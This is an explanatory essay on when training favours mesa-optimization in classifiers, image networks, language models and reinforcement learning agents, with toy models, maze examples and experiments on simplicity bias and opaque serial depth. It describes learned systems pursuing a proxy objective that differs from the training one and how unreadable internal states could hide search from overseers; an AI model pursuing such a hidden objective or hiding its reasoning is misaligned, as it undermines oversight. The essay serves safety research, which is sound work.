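# When training favours mesa-optimization in classifiers, vision networks, language models and reinforcement learning agents

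## What mesa-optimization is, and when training favours it

Mesa-optimization occurs when a machine learning system produced by one optimization process runs another of its own. For example, a neural network trained to play a game might choose its moves by comparing several options against an internal standard of a good result. AI safety researchers took up the idea because this internal standard may differ from the one used in training. Training is more likely to produce such a network when the task rewards comparing options than when learned rules work just as well.

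A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of telling cats from dogs in photographs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the formula has to turn them into one answer, 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Before training, the weights have more or less arbitrary values and the answers are useless. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the answers are from the correct ones on a collection of labelled pictures. The usual procedure, gradient descent, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all these changes together, and repeats the step many times. Programmers hold back some pictures for a test, since a network can get a perfect score on its training pictures by memorising them.

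In reinforcement learning, a network, called an agent, takes actions in an environment. It receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, rather than the correct answer. Training then changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights for a low loss. It is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it uses is the base objective. A trained network that also meets the definition is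 a mesa-optimizer. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained the prefix as the opposite of "meta", since a meta-optimizer sits above the training process and tunes it, while a mesa-optimizer sits below it.

A system counts as an optimizer only if it runs a search internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the only search involved was done by the person who designed it. Hubinger and colleagues say that image-classifying networks, too, are generally not optimizers, although training optimized them for low error. Tic-tac-toe is their example of a task that does not favour mesa-optimization, because a handful of simple rules is enough to play it perfectly. The best chess programs of the time combined learned rules of thumb with a tree search that engineers had written by hand, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network trained to play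 chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search itself.

They also point out that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running an optimization algorithm, not a small agent inside it.

A network that searches has an objective for its search, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. It is whatever internal standard happened to produce good results during training, and no programmer writes it down. The paper illustrates the risk with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise, where every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, so the reward doesn't favour either as the mesa-objective. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

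An observer of that agent would infer a behavioural objective, the objective its behaviour appears to serve. Hubinger and colleagues formally define this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective, but it can be uninformative. A bottle cap's, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap. Watching an agent in the blue-door maze can show that it goes for red things, but not whether it searches for routes to them or follows a learned habit of turning towards red.

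### One maze, four kinds of training

A maze without coloured doors is also convenient for comparing kinds of training. One example is a square grid of open floor and wall squares, with a start and an exit.

A simple classifier labels mazes solvable or unsolvable from a few summary numbers, such as the share of open squares, the number of dead ends and the distance from start to exit. Its base objective is to match the correct labels. It does not receive the maze's layout, so it cannot trace a route. It can only learn patterns such as mazes with more open squares tending to be solvable.

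A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, receives the whole picture. It applies small filters across the image, each covering a few neighbouring pixels, and combines the results layer by layer. The label and the base objective stay the same. The network now has all the information it needs to answer correctly, but training may still lead it to rely on the share of open floor, and a real experiment suggests that it does. In *The percolating cluster is invisible to image recognition with deep learning*, Bayo, Honecker and Römer (2023) generated 310,000 random grids of 100 by 100 squares at 31 different densities of filled squares. A standard convolutional network learned to identify the density with over 99 per cent accuracy. The same design failed when the task was to tell whether a connected path of filled squares crossed the grid, which is equivalent to the maze question,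 and it appeared to go by density instead. To check, they built sparse grids with a path drawn from top to bottom and dense grids cut through by a cross of empty squares, adjusting other squares to keep the density the same. The tests on these grids confirmed that the network was going by density.

In a random grid of that size, a crossing path becomes likely once roughly 58.5 per cent of the squares are filled, so density alone gives the right label for most training pictures. Gradient descent could easily learn this simple rule. The experiment covers only one design and one family of training data, for which the shortcut was nearly good enough, so it does not show that convolutional networks are incapable of tracing paths.

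Even a network that labelled every maze correctly might not be a mesa-optimizer. A program can check whether a maze is solvable by marking the start, then repeatedly marking open squares next to marked ones until there are none left to mark. If the exit is marked, the maze is solvable. This procedure doesn't compare or score candidates.

Language models are networks trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Suppose the text records people walking through mazes, with a description of each grid followed by moves such as "right, right, down, left". The network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its loss is high when it gives the recorded move a low probability. The base objective is therefore to match the record, including detours and wrong turns, whether or not the moves lead to the exit. If the walkers planned their routes, predicting their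 moves well might still require something like planning. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility for predicting human behaviour in general.

A reinforcement learning agent has to walk the maze. At each step it observes its surroundings and chooses a move, and it earns a reward at the exit. The base objective is its expected total reward. Of the four set-ups, the 2019 paper concentrates on this one, though it says that mesa-optimizers could also appear under other kinds of training.

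### What to ask of a trained system

The definition bundles together several properties that can come apart, and it is easier to test for them one at a time:

- Does the system represent an outcome that steers its output?
- Does it compare alternatives?
- Does an internal score select among them?

The word "steers" matters because a network may encode information that it doesn't use. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads information off a network's internal activations, and find the position of the exit encoded there. To test whether the network uses that position, they have to change the activations and see whether the moves change accordingly.

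Applied to some possible ways of walking a maze, the questions give these answers:

| How the agent picks its moves | Represents an outcome? | Compares alternatives? | Selects by internal score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays a memorised list of turns | No | No | No |
| Follows the left-hand wall | No | No | No |
| Subtracts its own position from the exit's and steps along the larger difference | Yes | No | No |
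| Computes the straight-line distance to the exit from each neighbouring square and takes the nearest | Yes | Yes, one step deep | Yes |
| Simulates whole routes and takes the shortest that reaches the exit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that subtracts positions does have a goal, in the sense that changing its stored exit position changes where it walks. But it computes a single move from a formula, without comparing alternatives. On open floor it takes the same path as the agent that measures distances from neighbouring squares (ties aside), so watching them walk there would not reveal that only the second agent searches. Both get stuck in the first dead end that points towards the exit.

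Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, generalized this point in *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 definition. He distinguishes selection processes, which can try out candidates, get feedback on each and commit only at the end, from control processes, which have one run in which every action counts. An ordinary thermostat explicitly stores its target temperature and corrects deviations from it. A guided missile may even keep a simple model of where its target is heading, yet plot its course by formula. If so, it has a goal and a model of the world but still falls outside the 2019 definition. (Demski is not sure how real missiles work.) A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no identifiable stored target. A chess program is a controller in the game, since each move counts, but a selector internally, since it considers a great many moves before making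 one.

Next-token prediction shows why we should ask about the score separately. A predictor that gives "up" 60 per cent and "left" 40 per cent holds two alternatives at once. But if those numbers only reflect how often walkers went each way at similar junctions, no part of the predictor has evaluated either move by where it leads.

### Strict and broad readings

Demski later named the two cases in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher is a trained system that runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to help it reach an objective. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, which includes all mesa-searchers as well as systems that use "dumber" means such as feedback loops and memorised interventions.

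He prefers the wider notion, partly because any boundary around "search" looks arbitrary. Methods range gradually from brute-force enumeration of strategies, to search with smart shortcuts, to methods such as binary search that still step through possibilities but exploit the structure of the problem, to calculus, which computes a solution directly, and then to decision trees and plain lookup tables. He also argues that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective at bringing about the same bad result, it hardly matters what goes on inside them.

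Richard Ngo objected that the wider notion covers any highly competent policy, which makes it not very useful. Demski partly agreed and proposed excluding systems that are totally short-sighted, such as a question-answerer that steers nothing beyond its present answer, though he admitted he did not know how to define short-sightedness. He also gave an argument against his own preference. A system that has compressed its strategies around an explicitly represented goal can repeatedly err in the same direction in new situations, whereas there is little reason to expect the errors of a collection of habits to serve a common end. If that is right, the represented goal deserves more attention than the search.

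*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, takes an even more relaxed view. It compares present networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster does no proper tree search in that second, but relies on instincts shaped by years of slower analysis. On this view, mesa-optimization is a messy stack of heuristics with search-like parts, it grows gradually from one generation of models to the next, and current language models already do a little of it.

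The essay argues against tidy search on the basis of how the networks are built. A feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run the same machinery repeatedly, as a tree search does. It would have to store a fresh copy in layer after layer, and a search limited to as many steps as there are layers would probably perform worse than good heuristics that used the same space. The essay therefore predicts that networks trained on mazes or small packing problems will not rediscover the textbook algorithms for them. Readers disputed this prediction. One expected a network to learn the textbook method for a packing problem wherever the problem was small enough for the number of layers, and thought that copies in every layer might be worth the space if a general search process helped on many tasks.

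The broad reading could make every language model a mesa-optimizer to some degree since, as the essay concedes, an attention layer (the component with which a language model picks out relevant earlier tokens) already counts as search by a loose enough standard. It would then be hard to say which kinds of training favour mesa-optimization. The strict reading keeps that question answerable but risks overlooking systems that pursue goals very capably without search. It therefore seems best to reserve the term "mesa-optimizer" for systems that have all three properties, and to say which of the properties other systems have.

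### What pushes training towards search

Training pressure is how much a training set-up rewards a search-based solution over a heuristic one, or makes it easier to reach. It has several sources, which do not always act together.

The most obvious reason for training to favour mesa-optimization is better performance. If rules of thumb leave errors that a search would avoid, a model that searches gets a lower loss or a higher reward. For example, comparing routes may help an agent a lot if it meets a new maze every time, but not if it always meets the same small one.

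When two solutions perform equally well, training can also favour the one with the shorter description, a tendency called simplicity bias. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze so long and winding that a list of its turns takes more bits than a general method for solving mazes. Training with a simplicity bias might then produce the general method, even if that maze were the only one used in training.

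Neither advantage matters if training cannot reach a network that searches. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights and keeps to changes that improve performance immediately, or almost immediately. A searching network is reachable, in the 2019 paper's sense, only if a path of such changes leads to it and performance improves more or less steadily along the way. There may be no such path, because part of an optimization algorithm may be useless on its own. To compare routes, the maze agent has to propose them, work out where each one ends, score them, and use the scores to choose its move. Proposing routes without scoring them earns no reward, whereas the heuristic "step towards the exit if the square is free" earns some as soon as it is half learned. Heuristics therefore have an early advantage, and performance may have to get worse before training reaches a searching solution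 that would do better in the end. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think training's ability to escape such local optima is likely to be critical.

This is less of a problem if the parts of a search are useful separately, and they may well be. An internal record of the exit's location helps the agent that subtracts positions, and a rough prediction of the next square helps any agent avoid walls. An agent could acquire both during training because they improve its heuristics, and only later connect them into a comparison. That would fit the gradual picture in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* better than the view that a search algorithm has to develop all at once.

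Architecture also limits whether a model can become a mesa-optimizer. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be one, whatever the task rewards. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search algorithms. Recurrent networks carry information from one time step to the next, so they can save intermediate results and spread a long computation over several steps. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) suggests that this makes them more likely to learn search.

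This work was deliberately theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it at the time would require an artificial set-up made for the purpose. They also doubted that anyone could recognise it, because researchers could interpret little of what happened inside a network and "optimizer" had no general and precise definition. Researchers have since claimed to find instances in trained systems, including an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but anyone making such a claim still has to specify which sense of "optimizer" they mean.

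## The argument from varied tasks

The more varied the situations a network has to handle, the less training can prepare it for each one, and the more it gains from working out an answer as it runs. Hubinger and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model that uses the same unit to measure the work done during training and the work the network does as it runs.

### Optimization power in bits

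The unit comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). A process's optimization power is the number of times one has to halve the space of possible outcomes to get down to the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a quarter of the space, or two halvings, so the process exerted 2 bits of optimization power.

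Hubinger and colleagues apply this to policies, which are rules for what to do. To guarantee some level of performance, something has to eliminate the policies that fall short of it, and that takes a minimum number of halvings. A maze with ten junctions and two onward paths at each has 1,024 possible sequences of turns. If only one leads to the exit, singling it out takes ten halvings, or 10 bits.

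Training can supply those bits by adjusting the weights until the network makes the right turns by habit. Alternatively, the network can supply them at run time by comparing routes through the current maze. Yudkowsky describes a similar split for the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did the work of designing it once, while the machine had to optimize each game separately.

Training a network usually takes far more computation than running it once. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that, for many networks in 2019, it was best for training to do most of the optimization and produce finely tuned heuristics. But those heuristics have to work in every situation the network encounters, whereas a search at run time only has to solve the current one.

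### The 2019 toy model

Suppose an environment consists of a number of instances, such as different mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. The toy model has four quantities:

- *N* is the number of instances.
- *P* is the total optimization power that training applies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimization power that the trained network itself applies to each instance at run time.
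- *f(x)* is the part of *P* that training must spend to produce a network capable of *x* bits of search.

After paying for the search, training has *P* − *f(x)* bits left for tuning heuristics. No heuristic helps with two instances, so each instance gets only one *N*th of this. The search does not have to be shared out, because the network can direct all of it at the instance it is facing. Each instance therefore receives a total of

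(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the toy model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this total as large as possible. Training cannot spend more than it has, so *f(x)* is at most *P*, and the network's computing power sets an upper limit on *x*.

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. Without search, each instance gets *P*/*N*. Search adds *x* and subtracts *f(x)*/*N*, so it helps when *N* is greater than *f(x)*/*x*, the average amount of training needed for each bit of search. This condition does not depend on *P*, so longer training favours search in the toy model only by making *P* large enough to cover *f(x)*.

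### A worked example

The paper gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let *P* be 10,000 bits. Let *f(x)* be 2,500 + *x*² for a network that searches and 0 for one that does not. The 2,500 bits represent the machinery any search needs before it is useful, and *x*² represents the increasing number of bits needed to make the search stronger.

For a network that searches, the total is (7,500 − *x*²)/*N* + *x*. Each extra bit of search reduces the tuning for each instance by about 2*x*/*N* bits, so adding search raises the total until *x* reaches *N*/2. The total is then 7,500/*N* + *N*/4, compared with 10,000/*N* without search, so search gives a higher total once *N* exceeds 100.

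At *N* = 120, the best *x* is 60. Building that search takes 6,100 bits and leaves 3,900 for tuning heuristics, or 32.5 per instance. Together with the 60 from search, that gives each instance 92.5 bits, compared with 83.3 without search. The best network here is a hybrid that gets about a third of its performance from heuristics. Above roughly *N* = 173, all the bits go into building the search, and *x* stays at 86.6.

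Now suppose the network has only enough layers for 10 bits of search. The search machinery still takes 2,500 bits, so search is worthwhile only when *N* exceeds 260.

| Instances (*N*) | Bits per instance without search | With the best search | With search capped at 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 752.5 | 752.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| 120 | 83.3 | 92.5 | 71.7 |
| 260 | 38.5 | 86.6 | 38.5 |
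| 1,000 | 10 | 86.6 | 17.4 |

A network gets roughly ten bits by trying 1,000 random candidates and keeping the best. Getting sixty bits this way would take about a billion billion candidates, so a search that strong has to rule out many at once, for example by dropping every route that begins with the same dead end.

### Comparing four kinds of training

*N* counts the situations that need different policies, and there may be far fewer of these than training examples. A classifier that labels mazes from a few summary numbers can be trained on a million mazes and still need only one formula, so its *N* is close to 1. A small classifier also has little capacity to implement search.

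Image networks receive much more varied inputs, but one rule often covers them all. The network that learned to classify 310,000 random grids by their density had a rule that gave the right label for most of them, so training did not have to split its optimization among 310,000 separate cases. A convolutional network also has a fixed number of layers in which to compute its answer, which caps *x*.

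Text comes from many authors with many purposes, so a predictor may have to continue a recipe, a proof or an argument, and *N* could be very large. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of the paper's argument, observed that it hardly discussed supervised learning and suggested that a predictor trained on sufficiently diverse data could also become a mesa-optimizer. The toy model is consistent with that suggestion because it doesn't include rewards.

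Another reader thought that language models were evidence against the toy model. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with the same prediction policy, so the tasks evidently did not need completely distinct policies. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for language models than for people. Language models should show this pattern if most of the optimization happened in training, because tuned heuristics are of little use on instances unlike those they were tuned on. But the theory is a hypothesis, and a network that searches could also fail at rare tasks if its model of them is poor.

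The argument is strongest for branching environments, where each choice leads to a different set of further choices. A maze with 20 two-way junctions has over a million sequences of turns. *N* is very large if an agent gets a new maze in every episode, but it is 1 if the agent always gets the same maze. In that case, on this argument, reinforcement learning favours search no more than training a classifier on labels does. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by keeping each system's tasks narrow and combining many specialised systems instead of training one general one.

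### Recurrence, memory and generated text

The cap on *x* depends partly on how many operations a network can perform one after another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of simple operations between one readable token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 language models. At the models' maximum text lengths, the bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Input length has little effect; doubling it adds 8 operations in the smallest model.

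They also cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass. These bounds do not translate directly into bits of search, because even a shallow network can evaluate many candidates in parallel.

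Recurrence raises the cap, because the longest chain of operations in a recurrent network grows in proportion to input length. Hubinger and colleagues call a network's ability to save and recall intermediate results statefulness. A network that also kept its state between episodes could compute for even longer, though in 2019 they described such a design as completely hypothetical. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, an unreadable memory that persists between uses removes the bound on depth, because its contents may depend on any amount of earlier computation.

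Language models can get a similar benefit from the text they generate. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, which starts again from the first layer, so the network can write down an intermediate result and build on it. In a 2026 forum discussion of the essay *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, one participant compared this to a row of copies of the same person, each of whom hears what the previous one said, thinks for about a second and adds a word. He considered whether each token might contribute about 10 bits of optimization, but doubted that these bits simply add up. Another participant replied that a later pass can also read internal results from earlier positions, if they come from lower layers.

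The cap on serial computation within a single pass has changed little in recent years. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the depth of openly available language models depends mostly on the number of layers and has grown slowly. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed hidden states, instead of words, back into the network could raise the cap a great deal.

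DiffusionGemma produces text by repeatedly revising a whole block of tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if they can. The larger figure would leave much more room for a search that leaves no readable trace.

In the worked example, raising the cap from 10 bits to 20 lowers the break-even point from 260 instances to 145. A cap of 50 lowers it to its minimum of 100, because each bit of search takes the least optimization power to produce at 50 bits.

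### When engineers supply the search

Engineers can also write a search algorithm by hand and use training only to learn the objective or the heuristics that guide it, as they did in the strongest chess programs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this might reduce the benefit of learning another search inside the network.

The toy model alone does not produce this result. If built-in search adds 10 bits to every instance, the total rises by 10 for every value of *x*, so the best *x* stays the same. The benefit of learned search falls only if further bits are worth less once performance is good enough, or if the two searches would do the same work. In the example with 120 instances, suppose good performance takes 85 bits. Heuristics alone provide 83.3, so the network needs some search. Adding 10 bits of built-in search brings the total to 93.3, so the network no longer needs to learn search.

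Even when programmers write the search by hand, its objective may be wrong if it is learned in training. In the forum discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one participant thought a hand-written search gives programmers more control, because they know where to find the objective and can try to shape it. When the search is also learned, they first have to find which of the network's weights represent the objective.

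### Testing the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. Real mazes share walls, corridors and dead ends, and a heuristic such as turning back at a dead end helps in all of them. If 1,000 mazes fall into 50 groups and the mazes in each group can share heuristics, the effective *N* is 50, and search no longer has an advantage in the worked example.

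A reader in the same discussion had claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance. Another participant responded by inventing a game with practically no shared structure. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the cryptographic function SHA-256 scrambles the result. The first bit after ten turns decides the winner. Similar strings have unrelated results, so rules of thumb seem useless, and a player has to work through the possible continuations. The reader then restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks but could not yet say what made a task realistic. He pointed to the video games Dota and StarCraft, which networks had played very well without a built-in search. That is weak evidence against learned search, because nobody had established whether those networks searched internally.

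*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) adds a constraint that the toy model leaves out. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory at run time, and whatever it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. The essay concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believe, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that efficient search involves little enumeration. He argued that people solving hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies, which he counts as search. The reply was that such reasoning is not very search-like. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as search, but under either definition search uses run-time resources that the toy model ignores, so the model is too favourable to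 search.

The toy model also treats *f(x)* as independent of *N*, on the grounds that optimization is a general method that looks the same everywhere. A reader called this "blatantly false". Many problems that are hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure, and a good search uses that structure. It also needs information about which actions are available, where they lead and how good the results are, all of which vary with the environment. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that the difficulty of building an optimizer would vary somewhat between environments, but expected the amount of optimization required to vary more.

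If the machinery in the worked example required 50 bits per instance instead of 2,500 bits once, search would need more than 200 instances to be worthwhile. By then, the machinery alone would use more than the entire training budget of 10,000 bits.

Even *N* has no definite value, because two mazes may count as two instances, as one type of maze, or as part of a single task called navigation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is vague and propose varying diversity at one level while holding the others fixed. With this approach, one can say that more varied mazes favour search, other things being equal, but cannot compare the *N* of a text collection with that of a video game. Training experiments can avoid this problem by varying the number of tasks directly.

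Finally, the toy model assumes that training finds the best *x*, but gradient descent may be unable to reach it. In the example with 120 instances, the first 2,500 bits put into search bring no improvement, while the same number put into heuristics gives every instance 20.8 bits. Search catches up only after training has put about 3,200 of its 10,000 bits into it, when it provides about 27 bits. Unless parts of the search are already useful on their own, gradient descent would therefore end up with heuristics.

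Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their argument with evolution, which gave plants simple fixed responses but gave some animals brains that can find good actions in entirely new surroundings. A participant in the 2026 discussion tentatively suggested why gradient descent might behave differently. Evolution makes random changes and tests them over whole lifetimes, so a general ability gains an advantage each time an animal uses it. Gradient descent calculates the adjustments that would most improve performance on each training example and averages them, which may favour narrow solutions even where a general one would eventually do better.

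## The argument from simplicity bias

A separate argument for expecting mesa-optimization starts from simplicity bias, training's tendency to favour the shorter of two solutions that perform equally well. A search procedure describes a complicated policy briefly because it gives a method for finding answers instead of a long list of them. Training should therefore favour search on tasks that need a complicated policy.

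Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it carries out. Chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works well in all of them. A classifier trained on random noise, by contrast, has nothing to compress, because no method of producing the labels is shorter than the list of labels itself.

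### Counting the bits

Suppose the route through each maze has 40 junctions with two ways onward at each, so memorizing it takes 40 bits, and suppose a general maze solver takes 500 bits. These figures are illustrative and leave out the bits needed to recognise which maze is which. Twelve memorized routes take 480 bits and 13 take 520, so the solver is the shorter description when there are 13 or more mazes.

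This calculation assumes that the solver can reuse its parts. Search algorithms are short mainly because they repeat a few operations many times, and an ordinary program stores those operations once, as a loop. A feed-forward network needs a separate copy for each repetition. If 300 of the solver's 500 bits are a loop that has to run ten times, the network needs 200 + 10 × 300 = 3,200 bits. Memorizing 80 routes takes the same number of bits, so the solver is shorter only when there are more than 80 mazes.

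| Mazes | Memorized routes (bits) | Solver that stores its loop once | Solver with ten copies of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 3,200 |
| 13 | 520 | 500 | 3,200 |
| 81 | 3,240 | 500 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 500 | 3,200 |

Copying the loop also undermines the 2019 paper's example of a single maze so long that a general solver is shorter than the memorized route through it. The example works for a program with a reusable loop once the maze has more than 500 junctions. But if a feed-forward solver needs ten copies of the loop to cover 40 junctions, every four extra junctions require another copy, which adds 300 bits to the solver and only 4 bits to the memorized route. The feed-forward solver is therefore longer than the route through any single maze, and it can be shorter than the memorized routes only if there are more than 75 mazes, however long they are.

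The copies are also harder to learn than a loop. Gradient descent changes the weights of each layer separately, so a network that has learned one round of the procedure in its third layer still has to learn the next round in its fourth.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which determines a brain's structure only indirectly. This "information funnel" puts pressure on the brain's design to be compressible. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every weight directly.

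Even where compression is an advantage, the shortest method may not be a search. An agent that follows the left-hand wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, without comparing routes. This rule takes very few bits to encode, so if the reward depends only on reaching the exit, simplicity bias should favour it over a route planner. A reward for taking the shortest route would rule out wall-following. The argument therefore requires both a complicated policy and a task on which every short heuristic does badly.

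### Do networks prefer simple functions?

Some of the best evidence for a simplicity bias comes from untrained networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so the network's function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

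They gave the network random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, whereas practically none would appear twice if all were equally likely. They estimated that the probabilities of different functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that their strings of answers contain many repeated patterns and compress well. A four-layer convolutional network, tested on 1,000 photographs, showed a similar bias by another measure of complexity.

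In one experiment, training by gradient descent favoured the same few sets of predictions as choosing weights at random from those that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used both methods to obtain networks that correctly classify 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even. Drawing random weights until some fit all 10,000 digits would take far too long, so they used a mathematical approximation for the second method. They sampled a million results from each method and compared their predictions for 100 further digits. About 10³⁰ sets of predictions are possible, but a few tens of them made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. For these, the two methods' probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

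The researchers also found good agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and, less closely, for a recurrent network on film reviews. They concluded that most of the bias is present in the network's design before training starts, and that the choice of training algorithm matters less.

A simplicity bias has to be very strong to be useful. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test half. They weakened the simplicity bias of one type of network by drawing its initial weights from a wider range. This made it much worse at learning simple functions, even though it still produced the simplest functions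 about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a learner will mostly pick complex functions unless the probability of each one falls about as fast. Both versions of the network did poorly on very complex functions.

This supports the first premise of the argument, but simplicity bias can also keep a network from learning the better solution. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which several features predict the label. In one, each image shows a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles did not change their answers, although one of the designs told cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

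In another data set, the simple feature could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100 per cent. Networks trained with all these features relied on the simple one and scored about 95 per cent. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features from the same number of examples and scored 100 per cent.

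The alternatives to search usually include shortcuts like these as well as memorized answers. In the maze example, the alternative to a 500-bit solver may be a 20-bit rule that is right 95 per cent of the time, in which case simplicity bias favours the rule.

How much data there is can decide which solution is preferable. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest total description of a data set, which is

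*L* + *N* × *d*

bits. Here *L* is the description length of the model, *N* is the number of examples, and *d* is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. The maze comparison has the same form. For the solver, *L* is 500 and *d* is 0; for the memorized routes, *L* is 0 and *d* is 40. With few examples, a crude model with a small *L* gives the shortest total. With many, a small improvement in *d* can justify a much longer model.

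To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colours were an easy but unreliable clue, while watermarks at the edge of the image were reliable but required memorizing many patterns. The formula predicts how much data networks need before they switch from colour to shape, or from shape to watermarks. Across the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually. The researchers also estimated *L* from how quickly a network learns to use a feature, so a "short description" in this experiment means one that a network can learn from few examples.

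If the formula holds more widely, training will favour a search algorithm that improves predictions even slightly, despite its length, given enough data. The networks that stayed at 95 per cent might have switched with a larger training set, so they do not refute this. But they show that a training set can be large enough for a network to learn the better solution and still too small for training to favour it.

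Both experiments used artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say researchers rely on such data because "feature" has no general and rigorous definition. The bias also depends on design choices. Teney and Jiang (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used training to find better activation functions, the formulas that units in a network apply to their inputs. For image classification, the best functions were nearly identical to the standard ones. On some other tasks, including algorithmic ones, networks did better with activation functions that favoured more complex solutions. The standard bias may therefore suit a task like maze-solving less well than it suits image classification.

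### Simple functions and simple algorithms

The argument depends on training favouring short algorithms, but these experiments measure the simplicity of functions, defined by their outputs. Different algorithms can compute the same function, as with the two maze agents that take the same path across open floor although only one of them searches. When Valle Pérez and colleagues count how often a function appears, they include every weight setting that produces it, regardless of how the network computes it. Even a strong bias towards that function therefore doesn't determine which of the two algorithms training will find.

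Whether a function counts as simple also depends on how complexity is measured. In theory, a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. By that standard, perfect play in chess is simple, because a short program could examine every possible continuation, given enough time. But no method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which detects repeated patterns. A list of the best moves in a billion chess positions would contain few such patterns, so it would probably count as complex.

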